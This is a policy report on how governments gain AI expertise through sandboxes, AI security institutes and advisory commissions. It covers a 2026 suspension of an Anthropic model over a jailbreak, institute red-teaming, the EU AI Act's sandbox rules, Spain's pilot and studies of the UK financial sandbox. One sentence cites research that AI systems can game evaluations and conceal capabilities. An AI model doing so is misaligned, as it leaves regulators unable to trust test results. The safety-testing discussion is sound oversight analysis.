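# Regulatory Sandboxes, AI Institutes and Advisory Commissions as Sources of Government Expertise

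## What technical expertise governments lack, and three ways to build it

Governments that write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) need to know what AI systems can do, how they fail and whether their safeguards work. The companies that build the systems have most of that knowledge, and officials mostly learn it from them. Governments have tried three kinds of institution to narrow the gap. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Specialist AI bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), employ technical staff to examine AI models or the companies behind them. Advisory commissions bring in outside experts from several disciplines. The three differ in how much in-house expertise they leave behind, meaning technical knowledge among a government's own staff. Staff with that knowledge can test a claim themselves instead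 of relying on a company or a consultant.

Such expertise is already routine in some other industries. US government staff run cars into walls with crash-test dummies inside, publish the data and use it to set safety standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with AI, where the industry largely polices itself.

The gap matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments can narrow it with model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one such test. In April 2026, the institute's staff gave the model, made by the US company Anthropic, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which they estimated would take a human 20 hours. The model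 completed the attack in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the staff could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended one.

### A decision about one model

In June 2026, US officials had to decide quickly whether a new frontier model was safe enough to stay on the market. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered the company to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

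The trigger was a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, that Amazon researchers had found. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. An administration official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

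Whether to step in depended largely on how much the jailbreak would help an attacker. Anthropic has since proposed scoring any jailbreak on four points, as part of an industry standard it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. These points are a fair list of what an official needed to know that Friday. The last row of the table adds the downsides of intervening, which a severity score leaves out.

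| What the official has to know | Who could find out |
|---|---|
| Does the jailbreak give an attacker more than weaker models and existing tools already do? | Anyone able to run the same task on other models |
| For how many different kinds of attack does it work? | The developer, or government testers with long access to the model and its safeguards |
| How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into a real attack? | Testers who have the report and can repeat the method |
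| How easily could someone else get hold of the technique? | Security researchers and intelligence agencies |
| Who loses if the model goes offline? | Customers, including allied governments that use it to find weaknesses in their own systems |

The top row was probably the easiest to check, since it needed little more than other models already on the market. Anthropic ran the comparison and reported that many less capable models found the same software flaws, and that every model it tried could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it wanted to get its product back on sale. Amazon was hardly neutral either, since it sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and also builds its own. The security executive Katie Moussouris soon offered an outside view. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's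 Fable* (2026), she called the government's response "way out of line" with the contents of the report, but she had received the report from Anthropic, not the government.

According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. That position is understandable for someone who cannot measure the danger, but it has a serious drawback, because it treats a trivial jailbreak and a grave one alike. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked a larger number of harmless requests. By then, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small testing unit in the Commerce Department since renamed CAISSI, had tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's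 researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The same problem arose again later that month, when officials asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked for such a limit before a launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The commerce secretary wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. That goal is sensible, but it requires people in those parts of the government who can do the testing.

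### Why asking the company is not enough

Economists call this information asymmetry, where one party knows things that the other needs and cannot easily check. The usual remedy is disclosure, which assumes that officials can understand the results developers give them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that disclosure loses most of its effectiveness once AI systems can game evaluations and conceal capabilities. The paper also uses a distinction by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans between interactional expertise, which lets a regulator talk credibly with developers, and contributory expertise, which is the ability to build the systems oneself. AI governance today relies on interactional expertise. In the Fable case, that would have let an official follow what both companies were claiming, but choosing between the claims required someone who could run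 the comparison.

Dependence on companies for knowledge can also lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards the interests or outlook of the industry it oversees. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which draws on a survey of the subject by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, notes that firms offer regulators real expertise mixed with self-interest, which can bias the decision. Even without bribery, an official who hears one industry's account of what is feasible, month after month, may come to share it in good faith.

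It is hard to establish how far this has happened in AI policy. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined one channel, the written comments that anyone may send to a US federal agency. They compared the sources that different groups cited in 2,664 substantive comments on 40 AI-related proposals and information requests. At equal length, comments from businesses contained less evidence than the others, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and more law. So companies do not seem to be overwhelming agencies with technical material through written comments. The result is only weak evidence about other channels, and Amazon's chief executive, for example, did not file a comment. Counting citations also gives little weight to a company's unpublished test of its own model, which may cite nothing and still decide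 the matter. Tran and colleagues also repeat the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's caution that a rule that matches an industry's wishes does not by itself prove capture, because the industry may have been right.

*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) argues that companies' failings do not justify a government role, because government lacks technical expertise, processes information poorly and responds late, while market pressure leads companies to make their systems safer. The paper is right to compare government's failings with those of companies, but it treats government's lack of expertise as fixed, and there is evidence that this can change. AISI's staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Market pressure had not closed those gaps before the models reached AISI.

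### Buying advice and employing staff

A government short of experts will often hire consultants, because a consultancy contract avoids fixed pay scales and slow recruitment. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies both as obstacles to hiring specialists as staff.

A consultant under contract answers a question that the client wrote. If nobody on the client's side understands the subject, nobody can tell whether it was the right question, or choose between two consultants who disagree. The official must still take an outside party's word, as in June 2026, although the party is different. When the contract ends, most of the knowledge leaves with the consultant, and the government faces the same problem with the next model. Hiring a consultant can also take too long. The order on Fable 5 came three days after the release, and few governments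 can award a contract in that time.

Conflicts of interest are also easier to manage among staff than among consultants. The Star reports that Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined. A consultancy may well have AI companies as clients. Bought advice still works well for a bounded task, provided that someone inside government can specify the work and check it.

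### What each side gives and gets

Companies and independent experts have no general duty to educate officials, so each of the three institutions rests on an exchange.

In a sandbox, the regulator offers a company guidance on how to comply with the law, or a waiver, which is a temporary release from a rule or a promise not to enforce it. In return, the regulator can observe a real product in use. *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a Singaporean testing pilot in which a chatbot handled questions safely in English but leaked confidential information when testers asked in Mandarin. A regulator reading the company's English documentation would not have found that. Spain has used a sandbox pilot to work out what the European Union's AI Act requires of high-risk AI systems, which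 are those in categories, such as hiring or medical devices, that face the Act's strictest product duties. However, regulators need some expertise to learn from what they observe, and the OECD reports that they often lack it.

A specialist body can get access to models by agreement or by law. AISI has no regulatory powers, so it offers companies a useful service. Its staff break through a model's safeguards and tell the developer how they did it, and the developer repairs them. CAISI also works by agreement, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies whose models it tests, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The European Commission's AI Office has the legal power to request evaluations of general-purpose models and to fine their providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according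 to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026).

Developers tend to give outside evaluators little access when it is voluntary. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) finds that evaluators often get limited use of the model, limited information about it and little time, all of which make a test more likely to miss a danger. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) add that most outside tests examine a model through its external interface before release, but some of the risk lies in how developers use their models internally. They want independent assessors to have access like an employee's.

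The line between voluntary and compulsory cooperation is also blurry. After the Fable order, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to important new models, its own technical staff to work alongside the government's evaluators, and computing power for their tests. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while facing the risk that the government could switch its models off again. The offer would give officials a much better view of Anthropic's models, but they would be testing those models with Anthropic's staff and computers, and people who study regulatory capture worry about that kind of closeness.

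Outside experts give a commission their time mainly in return for status and a say in policy. US President Donald Trump, for instance, has commissioned a report on AI risks from the Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a standing panel of outside advisers. The chance to influence policy also attracts people with a cause to promote. Tran and colleagues borrow a distinction from science policy between issue advocates, who bring evidence that narrows the choice to a favoured policy, and honest brokers, whose evidence widens the choice. A government that cannot tell them apart may lend a commission's authority to advocacy.

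Expert commissions on new technology go back decades, but regulatory sandboxes and public bodies devoted to AI are recent:

- 2016: the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opens a regulatory sandbox for financial products, which many other countries copy.
- October 2023: the UN Secretary-General appoints a High-level Advisory Body on AI.
- November 2023: the UK announces AISI, under its original name of AI Safety Institute, and the United States announces the institute that later became CAISI.
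- January 2024: the European Commission establishes the AI Office, seven months before the AI Act enters into force.

### From expertise to better policy

Any of these exchanges can go well and still change nothing. For expertise to improve policy, five things have to happen in order, like links in a chain:

1. People and access: the government has staff or advisers who can test a claim, and they can get at the product or model.
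2. Findings: they learn something that officials did not know.
3. Use in a decision: the findings reach whoever decides, in time, and carry weight.
4. A better rule: the resulting rule or order is more accurate, workable, proportionate or timely than it would have been.
5. A better outcome: the rule changes what companies do, and people are safer or better off for it.

If any link breaks, the earlier ones are useless for policy. The Fable order may be an example. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and AISI were among the testers who had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards before launch, so the people, access and findings were in place. It is unknown whether anyone consulted those findings before sending the letter, because the government did not publish the order, its reasons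 or its legal basis, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes.

Secrecy can keep a government institute's findings from everyone outside a small circle. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Trump administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports on models. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in August the White House declined to publish its framework for vetting frontier models, so that only participating companies would know the details. Federal officials may still use CAISI's unpublished findings, but state legislatures and foreign regulators cannot.

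When AISI reports a weakness and the developer repairs it, the public may be safer even without an official decision or a rule change. This benefit depends on the developer's willingness to act and is limited to companies that give the testers access.

Sandboxes more often fail at the step of turning findings into rules. The OECD reports that even South Korea, which has long experience of regulatory experiments in many sectors, has trouble using sandbox results to improve regulation. It is harder still to find out whether a better rule leads to a better outcome, because that requires a comparison with what would have happened without the sandbox.

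## How a regulatory sandbox works, from application to exit report

Most regulatory sandboxes follow the basic sequence that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced in 2016. A company applies with a new product. If the FCA accepts the application, they agree on a small live test and safeguards for the customers who take part. A case officer monitors the test for some months. The company then submits a final report and decides whether to launch.

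The FCA set five conditions for entry. The product had to fall within financial services, offer something new and promise a benefit to consumers. The company had to be ready to test, and it had to show that it needed the sandbox. The last condition saves a regulator a lot of work by excluding companies that could launch without the sandbox and mainly want the regulator's name in their publicity.

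Companies need the FCA's authorisation to sell most financial services in the UK, and the full process is slow and expensive for a start-up. Inside the sandbox, the FCA could grant a restricted authorisation that covered only the test. It could also give guidance on the company's case, or promise in writing not to take enforcement action while the company kept to the agreed terms. It could waive or modify one of its own rules, but could not set aside an Act of Parliament.

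A place in a sandbox is usually worth less to an AI company than to a would-be bank, because companies can sell most AI products without anyone's permission. AI regulators therefore have to attract companies with something else, and what they offer affects what officials can learn.

### The steps, and the staff they need

Articles 57 and 58 of the EU's AI Act set out much the same sequence as the FCA's. The wording as amended in 2026 is in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. The Act requires member states to give their authorities sufficient resources for sandboxes but does not specify an amount, so anyone estimating the staff time has to work from the tasks.

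AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, uses a handful of invented products to teach companies about the Act. One is software that assesses employees and recommends which to promote. It counts as a high-risk AI system because it affects people's careers. Suppose its developer wants to join a sandbox.

The authority first publishes a call that explains who may apply. Under Article 58 the criteria have to be transparent and fair, and a developer may apply together with a customer, in this case perhaps a large employer. Officials can learn what companies are building and which parts of the law confuse them, even from applicants they later reject. The applicants are a skewed sample, since a company that plans to ignore the law is unlikely to apply. The work at this stage is light and mostly legal, though somebody technical should help write the criteria. Marcelin, in *AI regulatory sandboxes*,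 a briefing for the European Parliament, cites Claudio Novelli and colleagues, who argue that a system in early development needs different support from one that is nearly finished, and that the criteria should lead to different tracks. Each extra track adds to the authority's work.

Selection is harder, because officials have to judge claims about products they have not yet seen working. They must decide, for example, whether the promotion software is really high-risk and whether its developer has enough data to test it. Under Article 58, officials should answer within three months. Spain received 44 applications for its sandbox, and at that volume an authority would have to settle more than three a week. Selection also limits what officials can learn later. If learning were the only aim, they would pick the products for which they least understood how the law applies, but a minister who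 wants a public success would prefer safer choices.

The company and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the objectives, conditions, timetable and methods of the test. For the promotion software, the plan might say that the system will assess past candidates whose careers are already known, that the testers will compare error rates for men and women, and that a gap above a set figure counts as a failure. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and a sandbox plan is one of the few places where an official has to turn that requirement into a number for a real product.

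Negotiating the test may be the most instructive step for the regulator, and it is also the one where a shortage of in-house expertise does the most damage. If the developer proposes the test and an official without technical training signs it, the sandbox will produce the company's own evidence with official approval. A proper negotiation needs a lawyer and a machine-learning specialist, probably for several weeks. Since the software processes personal data, Article 57 also requires the authority to involve the data protection regulator, whose staff have other work.

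During the test, the company runs its system and the authority supervises, advises and watches for risks. If it finds a serious risk that nobody can reduce, it can suspend the test or end the company's participation, and it has to inform the AI Office. Officials learn more when they look more closely. Running the system on fresh data takes far longer than the afternoon needed to read the developer's results, but such a test exposed the leaky chatbot in Singapore. The test stage also takes the most staff time, because the work grows with every participant. If one specialist can follow three projects properly, a sandbox with twelve needs four specialists for its whole duration.

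Under the AI Act, the authority writes an exit report when the test ends, covering what the company did, the results and what both sides learned. In the FCA's model, the company wrote the final report and the FCA reviewed it. The AI Act's approach is more work for the authority but better for in-house expertise, because it is difficult to write a useful account of a test without understanding it. The authority loses that benefit if it pays a contractor to write the report.

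The exit report is worth money to the company. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its developer must show that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called conformity assessment. For some products, an independent testing organisation called a notified body does the assessment. Notified bodies and market regulators must take the exit report "positively into account" and speed up their own assessment to a reasonable extent. Developers therefore have a strong reason to press for a favourable report from officials who have worked alongside them for months.

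The last step is publication of the exit report, which happens only if the company and the authority both explicitly agree. Even the Commission and the European AI Board, where the member states coordinate their work on the Act, need the company's consent to read it. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes the aim as making the lessons of sandboxes available to everyone who develops AI. The consent rule works against that aim, because companies would probably be most willing to share favourable reports. A developer whose promotion software turned out to be biased can keep that result from everyone except one national authority.

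The secrecy exists because few companies would show an unfinished product to a regulator if competitors could read about its faults a year later. As a compromise, the Act requires each national authority to send a separate annual report to the AI Office and the Board, starting one year after its sandbox opens, and a final report when the sandbox closes. These reports must cover incidents and lessons learnt and, where relevant, recommend changes to the Act. The authority must publish the annual reports, or abstracts of them, online. If the authority writes them in enough detail, a regulator in another country could learn that hiring software tends to fail in a certain way, without learning whose software it was.

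### Releasing companies from rules, or only advising them

Regulators can learn quite different things from a sandbox that grants waivers and one that offers only guidance, even if both follow all these steps. With a waiver, officials see what happens when a rule does not apply, and they may find that it was unnecessary. A guidance-only sandbox leaves every rule in place, so officials can learn whether companies understand a rule and can afford to follow it, but they cannot see what the rule prevents.

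A waiver that produces no accidents is limited evidence for repealing a rule, because a company that has competed for its place and knows that a case officer is watching will probably behave better than its competitors would if the rule were repealed for everyone. Twelve careful companies operating without an accident therefore do not show that the rule can be safely repealed, although an accident among them would be more informative.

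Existing and proposed schemes fall at several points between full release and plain advice:

| Scheme | What a participant gets | What still binds it |
|---|---|---|
| FCA sandbox | Restricted authorisation, waivers of FCA rules, promises not to enforce | Acts of Parliament and the agreed limits of the test |
| AI Growth Lab (UK, proposed) | Temporary relaxation of specific legal requirements | Every requirement that the government leaves in place |
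| AI Act sandboxes | No fines for breaking the Act, if the company follows the plan and the guidance in good faith | The Act's duties, liability for damage, the authority's power to stop the test |
| AI and Digital Hub (UK) | Help from several regulators at once | All rules |
| Danish data protection sandbox | Advice on data protection law | All rules |

The two guidance-only schemes at the bottom come from a survey by Cullen International (2024). Through the AI and Digital Hub, several British regulators helped companies show that an AI product met the regulators' various requirements. The Danish sandbox was to give companies and public bodies expertise on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. In that arrangement, knowledge flows mainly from the regulator to the participant. This helps when the regulator knows the answer, as a data protection authority often will, but it helps much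 less when the question is how a new kind of model behaves.

Guidance-only schemes are popular partly because they are easy to set up. A regulator can usually give advice under its existing powers, while a waiver needs a legal basis for every rule it relaxes. In October 2025, for example, the UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab and asked for evidence on it. Companies would test AI products in fields such as healthcare and transport while specific legal requirements were relaxed or suspended for a limited time. Many of those requirements are in statute, and a waiver like the FCA's cannot relax them, so the lab would need new powers from Parliament.

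The government also asked whether it should run the lab centrally or leave that to the regulators in each field. A central team would see many products and could build a strong technical staff, but the health regulator would still have to learn about medical AI second-hand. If the regulators ran it, the people who write and enforce the rules would gain the knowledge directly, but each regulator would have to find its own specialists. Utah's AI office, by comparison, negotiates regulatory relief with one company at a time.

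Sandboxes under the AI Act offer something between a waiver of the rules and advice on following them. Participants must still meet the Act's requirements and are liable for any harm they cause during a test, but they are protected from administrative fines. This protection also covers fines under other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance.

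If the promotion software's developer follows an official's advice in good faith and the advice is wrong, the authority cannot fine the developer for the result. Officials therefore need to know a fair amount about AI before they start, although the sandbox is supposed to be one of the ways they learn. Officials who are unsure will tend to give vague guidance, which is safe for them but nearly worthless to the company. They could also rely on the developer's own view of what is feasible, in which case the protection from fines covers whatever the developer wanted to do anyway.

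Poor supervision in one country can also affect the others. Under the Act, every member state is meant to recognise participation in a sandbox and give it the same legal effect. Marcelin warns that some authorities will have more resources than others and that companies might choose a sandbox because it is less stringent. An exit report from the weakest authority in Europe would then help a product pass its checks in every member state. It is hard to say how likely this is, because companies would also want advice from experts, who work for the better authorities.

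### Europe's deadlines and unfinished rules

The AI Act originally gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to have at least one AI sandbox running. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to move the deadline to 2 August 2027. A country can comply by setting up its own sandbox, sharing one with other countries or joining an existing one, provided that its companies get equivalent coverage.

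The new date is still late for many companies. The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in *AI Act* (2025), which the European Parliament's research service (EPRS) updated in October 2026. Suppose a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and the developer of the promotion software applies that day. If the authority takes the full three months, the developer gets its answer in early November and has a month left to agree on a plan, run the test and fix any problems. This is still better than the original timetable, which had the sandboxes and those rules due on the same day, and developers of later products will have more time.

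Regulators face a similar problem. A sandbox that opens in August 2027 does not have to start reporting annually until August 2028, when the last of the high-risk rules take effect, covering AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices. Lessons from the late sandboxes can help revise these rules but will come too late to shape how they first apply.

Much of the practical detail depends on an implementing regulation that the European Commission has to write. The Commission published a draft in December 2025 and invited comments until 13 January 2026 (European Commission, *Regulatory Sandboxes*). The draft makes participation free for small and medium-sized companies and lets authorities recover costs from larger ones, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* (2025). In March 2026 the European Data Protection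 Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, sent formal comments (EDPS, 2026).

The Commission had still not adopted the draft in April 2026, when Marcelin pointed out that member states were having to design their sandboxes and recruit and train staff without it. The Omnibus then expanded the Commission's mandate, so its rules must also cover how authorities govern the sandboxes and how data protection authorities take part. The Commission has to submit the rules to a committee set up under the Act before it can adopt them. Until the rules are in force, the three-month limit and the free places for small companies are instructions to the Commission and do not bind national authorities.

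The Omnibus also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to set up its own sandbox at EU level. That sandbox would take the systems that only the AI Office supervises. These include AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer or corporate group, and AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include medical devices and other regulated products.

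The AI Office's sandbox could be the most useful in Europe for officials who want to understand frontier models, because the companies that build them would be eligible. But the European Parliament and Council gave priority access to small and mid-sized companies, and few of those train a general-purpose model and also sell a product built on it. A large developer can launch without joining, so it would apply only if it wanted the advice or the protection from fines. The companies most likely to apply may therefore teach the AI Office little about frontier models, which it most needs to understand.

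*Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) examines the difficulties that member states face in building capacity, coordinating with each other and making sandboxes attractive to companies. Marcelin reports that, by Ahern's count in August 2025, only Spain had a sandbox running, five countries were setting one up, four had announced that they would and 16 had not made their plans known, which leaves one of the 27 unaccounted for. The count is out of date because Spain's sandbox finished in June 2026, and other countries may have opened theirs by now. The AI Office has to keep a public list of planned and existing sandboxes, which should eventually make such surveys unnecessary.

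The EU has also started to promote sandboxes well beyond AI. On 4 December 2026, the Council of the EU announced that member states had agreed on common principles for them, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). Under the non-binding recommendation, governments should set clear conditions on matters such as eligibility, liability and confidential information, have procedures for stopping tests that fail or could cause harm, and make cross-border sandboxes easier. It also allows participants to get temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, which the AI Act's sandboxes do not grant.

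The effect on AI is likely to be indirect. When the Commission proposed the recommendation in September, it described a framework for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, according to the press release in Europalov's *(Forslag) Rådsrekommandasjon (EU) .../... om felles prinsipper for regulatoriske sandkasser* (2026). AI Act sandboxes keep their own rules, but an AI company might still benefit if a national rule outside the Act stands in its way.

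Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, calls the proposal a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. That could work if governments record their results in a form that others can compare. The recommendation only offers guidance on collecting and analysing results, and encourages governments and the Commission to jointly work out how to evaluate sandboxes. The Commission itself prepared no impact assessment for the proposal, according to a Dutch government note, 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026).

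### Spain's sandbox

Spain ran the EU's first AI sandbox from April 2025 to June 2026. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, in *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), reported 44 applications and said the applicants included 18 small and medium-sized companies and six start-ups. The organisers chose 12 high-risk systems. According to AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), these came from six fields: essential services, biometrics, employment, critical infrastructure, machinery and healthcare products.

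The companies went through three phases. They first received training and advice on their legal obligations. Then they analysed their systems and adapted them to the Act. Finally, they checked the systems' compliance through simulated conformity assessments, which rehearsed the check that a high-risk product will have to pass before it goes on sale. Some of these checks concerned paperwork and organisation, such as risk management, data traceability and human oversight. Others were technical and covered robustness, error rates and demographic bias, meaning differences in how well a system works for different groups of people.

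The Act's high-risk rules did not yet apply in Spain or anywhere else, so the sandbox had no rules to waive and no fines to protect participants from. In practice this was a guidance-only sandbox. Its early timing let participants discover that they failed a requirement before they could be fined for it, and let officials see which requirements caused trouble before they had to enforce them.

Eleven of the 12 systems finished, and their developers received diplomas at a closing event on 12 June 2026. The ministry did not explain in its announcement what happened to the twelfth. Its developer may have run out of money or changed its plans, in which case rule writers would have little to learn from the exit. But if the developer left because it could not meet a requirement at reasonable cost, that might be the most useful finding of the exercise for them.

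The main public product is a set of 16 guides, published in December 2025, halfway through the sandbox. Two introduce the Act, 13 explain technical requirements such as risk management, data governance and cybersecurity, and the last is a checklist tool. The guides are not binding, but a small Spanish company could use them to look up, for example, what a data governance file might contain. This is useful because the official technical standards that should explain how to comply are badly late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, as EPRS notes.

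The guides are less helpful as a record of what happened in the sandbox. Their running examples are invented: the promotion software, an insulin pump, a camera system that records working hours, a tool that decides on welfare payments and another that estimates whether a police complaint is false. These examples make good teaching material and protect the participants' secrets, but an official in another country cannot learn from them how often the real systems failed their bias tests, or which fixes worked. The organisers also used versions of this material to train the companies during the sandbox, so a reader cannot easily separate what the authorities already believed from what they learned from the 12 systems.

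Several groups shared the technical work. The ministry's directorate-general for AI promoted the sandbox, and AESIA supported it as one of the national market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale. The preface to the introductory guide credits the participating companies, the authorities expected to enforce the Act, an expert advisory group and "technical assistance", a term that usually means a contractor in Spanish public administration. The experts received their own diplomas at the closing event.

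This credit does not show how the four divided the work, which matters more for in-house expertise than the number of guides. The state kept the written knowledge, since AESIA publishes the guides and has undertaken to keep them up to date. The practical knowledge is probably more scattered. The companies kept what they learned, but what AESIA kept depends on who worked with them. If an AESIA inspector sat with a developer and noticed that a bias test used the wrong comparison group, or that a log file would be useless after an accident, Spain now has an inspector who can do it again. If a consultant or a professor on the advisory group noticed it, AESIA has at most a paragraph about it in a guide.

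How AESIA revises the guides will be an early test of its own expertise. In December 2025 it promised to update them once the Omnibus became law, which happened in July 2026. Staff who took part in the original work should be able to do much of the update themselves, but if the agency mostly supervised a contract, it will need another contract.

Spain will also soon need far more people with this experience. A bill that the government approved on 26 May 2026 would let other market surveillance authorities, and the authorities that approve testing organisations, open AI sandboxes in their own fields. Those responsible for policy in the field and for fundamental rights would have to take part. This would let officials who know medical devices or machinery work with the products they will later inspect, which the first sandbox did only in part. Each of these authorities would also have to find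 someone who understands the AI.

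## What studies of regulatory sandboxes have measured

Nobody can tell whether Spain's guides will help companies obey the AI Act, because the Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. Sandboxes for financial products have a longer record. Economists have studied the FCA's most closely and found fairly encouraging results for the firms that took part. They have reported very little about what the FCA's own staff learned or how its rules changed, which a government short of expertise would most want to know.

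### Money raised by British start-ups

In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) tested whether the FCA's sandbox helped financial technology (fintech) firms raise money, which was one of the FCA's stated aims. By mid-2019, 375 firms had applied and the FCA had accepted 118, in five cohorts that started between November 2016 and April 2019.

Cornelli and colleagues compared firms that entered the sandbox early with firms that entered later. A comparison with other start-ups would be misleading, because the FCA picks firms that it considers innovative, and investors may like such firms anyway. A firm that entered in 2016 and one that entered in 2019 had both satisfied the FCA, so the later entrant's fundraising in 2017 could be used to estimate how the earlier one would have fared without the sandbox. The economists used difference-in-differences,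 which compares the change in one group's fundraising with the change in the other's over the same period. This method removes fixed differences between firms and the effect of any boom or slump that affects them all. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. The economists found no sign that firms had started to raise more before they entered.

The study followed 56 firms quarter by quarter from 2014 to mid-2019, excluding large companies and firms with incomplete records. As a check, it matched 54 of these firms to 158 start-ups that never entered the sandbox but were similar in age, industry, location and stage of business, and had a chief executive of the same gender.

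| Outcome | Compared with | Result for sandbox firms |
|---|---|---|
| Capital raised | Firms that entered later | 15% more, or about $700,000 |
| Chance of raising any capital in a quarter | Firms that entered later | 3.1 percentage points higher, against an average of 6.1% |
| Still in business in early 2022 | Matched firms outside the sandbox | 75%, against 60% |
| Chance of receiving a patent in a quarter | The same firms before entry | 1.6%, against 0.8% |

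The matched comparison gave almost the same results for capital. The paper's headline claim that the probability of raising capital rose by 50% comes from the second row. That increase was from a low base, as a typical firm went from raising money in about one of every 16 quarters to about one of every 11. The effect on the amount raised peaked in the third quarter after entry and had faded after about two years.

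The 15% figure is less reliable than the 50% figure. The economists used logarithms, and because zero has no logarithm, they first added one to every amount. When most of the amounts are zero, as they were here, the resulting percentage depends partly on whether the data are in dollars or millions of dollars. Methods designed for data with many zeros also showed an increase, so the direction is probably right.

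The patent result rests on only about 16 quarters, at most, in which a sandbox firm received a patent. Patents usually take years to be granted, so the firms had probably applied for many of these before they entered the sandbox. The survival figures come only from the comparison with outside firms, and part of the gap may exist because the FCA chose companies that were already more likely to survive.

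### A stamp of approval

Cornelli and colleagues think the sandbox helped mainly by reducing investors' doubts and firms' regulatory costs. A case officer helps a start-up understand the rules, so investors can worry less about them. The gains were larger for younger and smaller firms, for venture capital deals, and for money from foreign and first-time investors, who know least about a firm. The gains were only about half as large where the chief executive had a background in financial law and presumably needed less help.

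Even if the FCA had only picked promising firms and published their names, investors would have taken its choice as a sign that experts had looked at the firms and liked them. That signal would have mattered most for young firms and for investors who did not know them, and the extra money would have arrived soon after the announcement. The result for lawyers also fits this explanation, since investors might already trust a lawyer to stay within the rules. The economists accept that selection could work as a "stamp of approval", although they believe the pattern points to something more. They also say firms may have put off fundraising until the FCA accepted them, in which case the sandbox would have changed the timing of the money more than the amount.

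Governments should care which explanation is right, even though start-ups need not. If start-ups benefit mainly from the regulator's stamp of approval, a regulator could help them just as much by awarding a prize, without months of supervision. The amount of money that firms raise also doesn't show whether officials learned anything from the supervision.

In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) also studied these five cohorts, but put more weight on selection. They separated any advantage that sandbox firms had throughout the period from any change after entry. For fundraising, they paired 38 sandbox firms with 38 similar high-growth start-ups. The sandbox firms were more likely to raise money, but this advantage was no greater after entry than before. In the raw figures, the share of quarters in which sandbox firms raised capital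 fell slightly after entry, from 19.6% to 16.2%. Sandbox firms also had more employees than their counterparts, again with no significant growth after entry.

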